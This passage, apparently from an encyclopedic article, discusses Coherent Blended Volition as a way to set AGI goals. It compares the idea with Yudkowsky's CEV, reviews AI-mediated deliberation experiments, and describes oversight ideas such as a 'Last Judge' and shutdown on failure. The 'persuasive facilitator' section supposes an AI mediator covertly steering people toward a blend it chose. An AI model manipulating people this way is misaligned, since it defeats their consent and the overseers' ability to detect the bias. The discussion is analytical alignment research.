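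Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. A value counted as wiser if it clarified what had mattered in the earlier one or balanced it with something else important. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows.

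A value that balances two others is a good candidate for a conceptual blend. In the survey, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. About three quarters gained respect for the other participants. Those whose first answers sounded ideological were just as likely as the rest to say that their values cards expressed what they cared about.

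However, the method avoided much of the conflict that CBV would have to face. Klingefjord and colleagues do not count ideological commitments such as being "pro-life" as values. They also asked how a chatbot should speak to one girl, and people who disagree about abortion law may still agree that she needs time and someone wise to talk to. They left the remaining conflicts, about 4% of cases, out of the graph. A majority was enough to draw an arrow, whereas CBV also needs the agreement of the people who hold the losing value. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which the researchers admit leaves the method open to the model's biases.

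### Getting people to take part

Later experiments tested smaller pieces of the procedure. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), Americans chatted online in groups for four three-minute rounds, some of them with AI suggestions for their messages. According to the paper, the suggestions can reduce people's tendency to seek out the like-minded. That is still far from blending opposing views, and only 6.4% of participants changed their stance even once.

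*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that put 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior who disagreed with them. When an AI posted arguments against the emerging consensus, the juniors felt less isolated and more satisfied. When it paraphrased the juniors' private views and mixed them with its own arguments, the seniors dismissed the messages as machine-written, and the juniors felt ignored. An AGI that spoke for people from their personal profiles might have the same problem.

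Such profiles are appealing because they save time. Even if a machine can read thousands of opinions, people still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. A representative that misjudged its owner could accept a blend that the owner would have refused. The Habermas Machine has a milder form of this problem because it predicts people's rankings. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in nonstandard English, and suggested letting participants see and correct the predictions.

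Some people may not join a discussion that an AI facilitates. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join such discussions, especially if they were skeptical of AI. If an AI facilitated a discussion about what an AGI should want, many of the people most likely to object might therefore stay away.

### A persuasive facilitator

The AGI that Goertzel and Pitt imagine would choose the panel, summarize its views and decide which conflicts to discuss next. A human chair has the same powers, but perhaps less skill in using them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international tournament. The debaters helped choose the positions they would argue for and spent an average of eight hours on paid preparation.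 They shifted people's attitudes to policies by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. The AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

That AI was arguing for a position, which a mediator should not do. But a facilitator with this ability could lead people to a blend it had chosen, and they might sincerely say that it contained the essence of their views. CBV's test is whether people agree, so it would not detect the steering.

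Tessler and colleagues checked for something like this and found no significant link between which side the machine's statements favored and which way opinions moved. This is reassuring about the Habermas Machine, which ran on a small model designed only to win approval. It is weaker evidence about a far more capable system, which might influence people through its choice of arguments or examples without favoring either side on that measure. Every group in the citizens' assembly also used the same machine, so if their opinions shifted in the same direction, the cause could be good arguments or a bias in the machine.

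One precaution is to give the AI a narrower job. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI helps people reflect before they join a discussion between supporters and opponents of a policy. It tells anyone who asks for facts to search for themselves. Organizers could also repeat a discussion with a different facilitator and compare the blends. A large difference could mean that the facilitator shaped the blend. Similar blends would be only weak evidence against this if both facilitators were language models, since Schapiro and colleagues found that different models often invent nearly the same things.

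### From an agreed text to a goal

Goertzel and Pitt leave much of the procedure undecided. They propose a blend for all of humanity, but a Delphi panel consists of experts. The AGI might pick panelists for their divergent views, but they do not say who would count as an expert on values, or when the discussion should end. The Habermas Machine's designers chose to stop after one round of criticism. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first about two thirds of the time, so further rounds might have improved it again. Values also change after a discussion ends. Goertzel had wanted CAV to evolve along with humanity, but he and Pitt give no rule for reopening a blend.

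The experiments offer little guidance on what to do if someone refuses to accept the result. The Habermas Machine returns the top-ranked statement even if some participants object to it, and the moral graph gives no answer where people cannot agree. A missing answer is acceptable for a chatbot, which can use its discretion, but an AGI managing the forest has to do something about the old trees, even if it only leaves them standing.

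Even a text that everyone accepts still has to be turned into a goal. Goertzel and Pitt say only that the consensus could be "appropriately utilized as input" for the AGI's top-level goals. If the villagers and conservationists agree that families should be able to make a living from the forest, someone must still decide what counts as a living, and how much risk to the river is acceptable in a year when wages fall short.

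One way to turn text into behavior is "constitutional AI", in which a language model compares possible answers using written principles and developers train on its judgments. A later version let members of the public propose the principles and vote on them. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the statements with broad support included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing", which give little guidance on how to answer a difficult question. Their values cards are more specific, because each describes what to look for in a particular kind of situation, but the researchers left training a model on the moral graph to future work. Both methods are designed to shape a chatbot's answers, whereas Goertzel and Pitt wanted the blend at the top of an AGI's goal system. The AGI would have to derive its other goals from the blend in situations that nobody had discussed.

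## The criticism of extrapolation, the replies, and the proposal's reception

Goertzel and Pitt call CEV a "moving humanistic vision", but object that programmers could implement it in too many ways, that people's extrapolated wishes might not agree, and that the result might make no sense to anyone alive. Two years earlier, in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel had also complained that extrapolation skips the growth that is part of being human. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper already contained replies to much of this, and some of those replies also count against CBV.

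### Judgment calls

According to the 2012 paper, choosing among the possible versions of CEV would take "highly subtle and non-rigorous human judgment calls". Yudkowsky himself gives an example in which the AI could model what someone would want after thinking for a year, or after growing up for another fifty. The two could give different answers, so somebody has to choose between them.

He concedes that such choices matter. Different starting programs might all lead to the same final design, or to several, each best by its own standard. He accepts either result "As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." He is stricter about programmers who dislike the outcome and try again, and would allow them only three attempts, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He considers anyone who needs more incompetent, even if they save the human species.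 Arbital gives another reason to distrust repeated attempts. After a dozen, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

CBV still requires judgment calls. Goertzel had admitted that CAV has many free parameters, and CBV replaces them with decisions about who takes part, how the moderator summarizes their views and how much of a view is "enough". Ordinary people can follow these decisions. A villager in the forest dispute can complain that the moderator forgot about firewood, but she would struggle to object to fifty years of simulated reflection because she couldn't tell how it would affect the result. She loses much of this advantage if the moderator is an AGI whose choices are just as hard to inspect.

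### When wishes do not agree

Goertzel and Pitt see no strong reason to expect humanity's extrapolated wishes to converge. They argue that equally intelligent people can have very different ethics because they had their experiences in a different order and began with different childhood assumptions about how to treat others. If so, giving everyone the same facts might not lead them to agree.

They are partly mistaken, however, in saying that CEV assumes convergence. The word "coherent" limits what the AI may act on, and does not predict that people will agree about everything. Where wishes diverge, the AI is supposed to keep the options open. If they are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely", which means that the AI calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down instead of guessing. To illustrate the limit, Arbital supposes that nearly everyone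 objects to being destroyed by a paperclip-making AI, but that people disagree about pizza toppings. A Friendly AI should then prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone.

Divergence can also arise within one person. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel points out that if Fred's wishes are inconsistent, he might grow into many different Freds, depending on what happens to him and on chaotic processes in his mind. An AI could average them, but it would have to choose a kind of average, and today's Fred might not regard any of these Freds as himself.

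Yudkowsky's notion of spread deals with part of this, because unpredictable wishes count for less. He also thought that a population might be easier to predict than a person. An AI that could not predict what one person would decide might still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree with some proposition. This works if people's unpredictable changes mostly cancel out. Goertzel had a reason to doubt that they would, because people's reactions to new beliefs depend on how those around them react, so a small accident early on might change how a whole society develops.

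The objection still raises doubts about how much an AI could do with whatever agreement it found. Agreement on preventing extinction would be very valuable, and choosing pizza toppings doesn't require a superintelligence, but many disputes fall between these extremes. In the forest dispute, keeping the options open means leaving the old trees standing, which is what the conservationists want anyway. There is little evidence about how far reflection would narrow such disputes. The British citizens' assembly changed opinions on some questions but not on Brexit, and an online discussion is weak evidence of what decades of learning would do.

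Programmers might also explain away real disagreement. Arbital advises that if wishes diverge everywhere, the programmers have probably defined extrapolation in a silly way and should rethink it. That may be good advice after one failure, but programmers who followed it every time would never discover that people want different things. Arbital allows for this, and says that if every reasonable definition failed, people would need a different idea of what it means to help them.

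### When most people agree on something terrible

Agreement can also be dangerous. Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" under CEV that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first program, because that would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone. He would let them stop the AI but not adjust it.

Arbital later specified a procedure for the off switch. The AI extrapolates everyone's volition, then extrapolates the project contributors' volition and uses it only to approve or reject the first result. If that result is rejected, the AI extrapolates everyone's volition again, this time leaving out the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. The AI checks this version against the contributors' extrapolated volition too, and a second rejection shuts the system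 down. The procedure protects a minority only if the contributors' extrapolated selves care what happens to that minority.

A group's bargaining also depends on what happens if it fails to agree. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one scheme for reaching a compromise, based on a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under that scheme, the parties negotiate in the knowledge that the alternative to a deal is a randomly chosen dictator. Suppose that 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, that the other 99% would create a heaven, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the expected value of having no deal is then:

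0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would do better to hand over the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell.

CBV is open to the same kind of pressure because it has no rule for a deadlock. If the AGI did nothing in a deadlock, people who preferred the status quo could get their way by refusing every proposal.

### Fred, Steve and Susie

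Goertzel and Pitt doubt that extrapolated wishes, even if they did converge, would reflect human needs "in any humanly comprehensible sense". Goertzel made a similar complaint in 2010 by rewriting one of Yudkowsky's examples.

In the original, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that Fred actually hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalization. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that there are no such beings, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

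In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel applies the same reasoning to a different decision. Fred now decides to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. Yet he believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being who feels no lust. He is also unconsciously attracted to Susie because she reminds him of his mother, and without that attraction he would be disgusted that he had wanted to marry her. The reasoning therefore concludes that Fred's volition does not include the marriage. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that imposed such a conclusion on him and told him it was what he really wanted.

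His version is effective because it removes the murder. Most readers will agree that nobody should help Fred kill Steve, but they may think so only because murder is wrong, not because they trust the extrapolation. Yudkowsky had tried to separate the two questions by saying that he would refuse to kill Steve in any case and was asking only whether the killing would help Fred. Readers who accept his answer about Steve but reject the same answer about Susie have probably not separated the two questions.

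But CEV would not necessarily stop the wedding. It acts on what humanity's extrapolated wishes agree about, and people might well agree that an AI should stay out of marriages. Yudkowsky pictured a good outcome as a small set of background rules that anyone could learn and that would not try to optimize the details of individual lives. However, he left these rules out of the first program. They are his guess at what people would choose, so Fred has no guarantee of them.

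Fred also has some protection because the case for acting weakens with distance, and Yudkowsky classed the change of mind about Steve as medium-distance. But his rule that a friend should give way if Fred still disagrees does not bind an AI, so Goertzel's worry remains.

Yudkowsky did not want CEV to lecture anyone, either. He wrote that it would have no moral authority and that people who disagreed with it had no duty to change their minds. He thought it should not argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they might stop working out their own philosophies. He wanted "a real CEV that will shut up and help". That would spare Fred the condescension, but if the AI did interfere with his life, it would not explain why.

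Goertzel had also seen step-by-step improvement of beliefs go wrong in software. He was using Probabilistic Logic Networks, his system for reasoning under uncertainty, to repair inconsistent beliefs by replacing them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. Sometimes the repaired set was very different from the original, even though a consistent set existed close by. He reports no figures and says CEV would not do exactly this, but the experience helps explain why CAV searches directly for a view close to people's own. Yudkowsky, however, did not think staying close was always a virtue, since a society that keeps slaves ought to end up with very different views.

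### Growth and the past's veto

Goertzel had an "uneasy feeling" that CEV bypasses something essential to being human. People grow by getting past their illusions, and part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out first and arranges his world accordingly, he loses the chance to discover it himself. CAV would instead summarize people as they are and change with them. Goertzel accepted that it would therefore probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

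Yudkowsky valued growth too. When Samantha Atkins asked him why humanity should not improve itself, he answered that he imagined people living under CEV only for a while, to give them "a breathing space to grow up". Once they were wise enough that their decisions matched their volitions, they could govern by direct vote. He and Goertzel differ over whether an AI may act on growth that has not happened yet. Yudkowsky thought it should, writing that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

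Yudkowsky defended this by asking whether the past should have a veto over the future. The question came up because programmers might want to look at CEV's outcome before letting the AI act on it. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to Americans in 1800. Some would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to give up slavery. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He thought any future much better than the present was bound to contain something that would horrify people today.

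CBV's acceptance condition gives people living now this veto. Suppose the Americans of 1800 had blended their values to guide an AGI. If nobody had consulted the enslaved, slaveholders and moderate opponents of slavery might have settled on a milder form of slavery, and all of them could have truthfully said that the blend contained enough of their own view. If the enslaved had taken part and everyone had a veto, the enslaved could have blocked any blend that kept slavery, but slaveholders could have blocked any blend that ended it. Slavery would have continued during the deadlock, unless someone had decided beforehand that the enslaved would go free if there was one.

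CBV's best defense is that people can revise a blend, as Americans could have done with theirs in 1830 or 1860. Goertzel and Pitt also expect the discussions to involve "many of the same kinds of extrapolation" as CEV, with people doing the extrapolating themselves. A slaveholder who spent weeks imagining an enslaved family's future with members of that family might change his mind through his own growth.

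But if revising a blend takes the same agreement as making one, those who profit from it can keep it indefinitely, with an AGI to enforce it. A blend could instead expire after a fixed term, so that the slaveholders would need new consent to continue. Goertzel and Pitt do not suggest this, and an expiry date would fit awkwardly with their wish to give AGIs stable goals.

CEV's builders would face a related dilemma over whether to check its result. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who write a CEV program and are horrified to find that the outcome has no glorious deaths in combat. If they look, they may throw away a better future than they can appreciate, but if they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in the program may turn their world into paperclips. Yudkowsky's tentative compromise was a "Last Judge", a single person who sees the outcome and can answer only yes or no. Arbital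 also suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off after a no, so that the programmers learn nothing else.

CBV in effect makes everyone a judge and lets them read and change the text first. This protects better than CEV against goals that nobody would want, but worse against prejudices that nearly everyone shares. CEV protects better against those prejudices only if extrapolation really would turn slaveholders against slavery. Yudkowsky wrote that it "seeks out the light in human nature", but added that he was not sure about this.

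### Reception

CBV drew little response, and Goertzel did not bring it up in a debate where it would have been relevant. From January to May 2012, around the time the paper appeared, he exchanged letters about AGI with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel mentions CEV only in passing, as one of the institute's characteristic positions. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) mentions neither CEV nor CBV.

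Goertzel and Muehlhauser argued instead about what Goertzel called the institute's "Scary Idea", that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence might pursue a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser thought a machine with this goal would be unlikely to change it. Goertzel expected an AGI that could revise its goals through experience to drift toward something more sensible.

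Goertzel's position may explain why he did not mention CBV. He put much of his hope in building a roughly humanlike mind, giving it goals that looked Friendly, and raising it with care in human society. If experience corrects an AGI's goals, its exact initial goals matter less. But the same process could also move its goals away from a blend that everyone had accepted. Goertzel ended by looking forward to another conversation "with a human-level AGI as the mediator", a role much like that of the moderator he and Pitt had proposed.

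Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, discussed the paper under the post *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. The poster found the case against regulating AGI convincing, but did not think the nine measures would work if an AGI became superintelligent very quickly. Others compared AGI regulation with the failed restrictions on cryptography. One reader said that the ninth measure, developing AGI soon, coincided with Goertzel's own interests.

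Nobody there discussed CBV. The closest idea was a commenter's plan for a community whose members would earn reputation points for promoting goodness, keep them in a ledger like Bitcoin's, and use them to adjust an AGI's lower-level goals. Unlike CBV, the plan has a definite rule for how much say each person gets, but it does not require the losing side to accept the result.

At least one later summary overstates CBV's ambition by describing the blend as a solution no human would disagree with. Goertzel and Pitt promise less, since a person could find enough of her own view in the blend and still dislike much of the rest.

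A proposal closer to CBV appeared three years later in the same journal. In *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, Cox (2015) quotes Goertzel and Pitt on biasing the odds toward Friendliness and adopts that aim. He mentions neither CBV nor CEV and draws on negotiation research. He wants AGIs to learn ethics as a dialogue in which the parties look for the interests behind their stated positions and invent new options.

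His example comes from the philosopher Michael Sandel's course at Harvard, where Sandel asked students whether a doctor should kill a healthy patient to provide organs for four dying ones. One student proposed taking the organs from one of the four, who would have died anyway, to save the other three. Like the paid guardians in the forest, this proposal changes the options instead of choosing between them. Sandel said that it spoiled the philosophical point, but Cox thinks teachers should encourage exactly this kind of thinking.

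Cox also proposes a "Rainbow Rule": treat others as they would have you treat them. He considers consent insufficient, because negotiators may all agree to something "abusive to third parties". He thinks they should therefore also consider the creatures and principles that nobody in the negotiation represents. In America in 1800, that would have meant asking how a blend affected enslaved people, even if nobody had invited them to the discussion.
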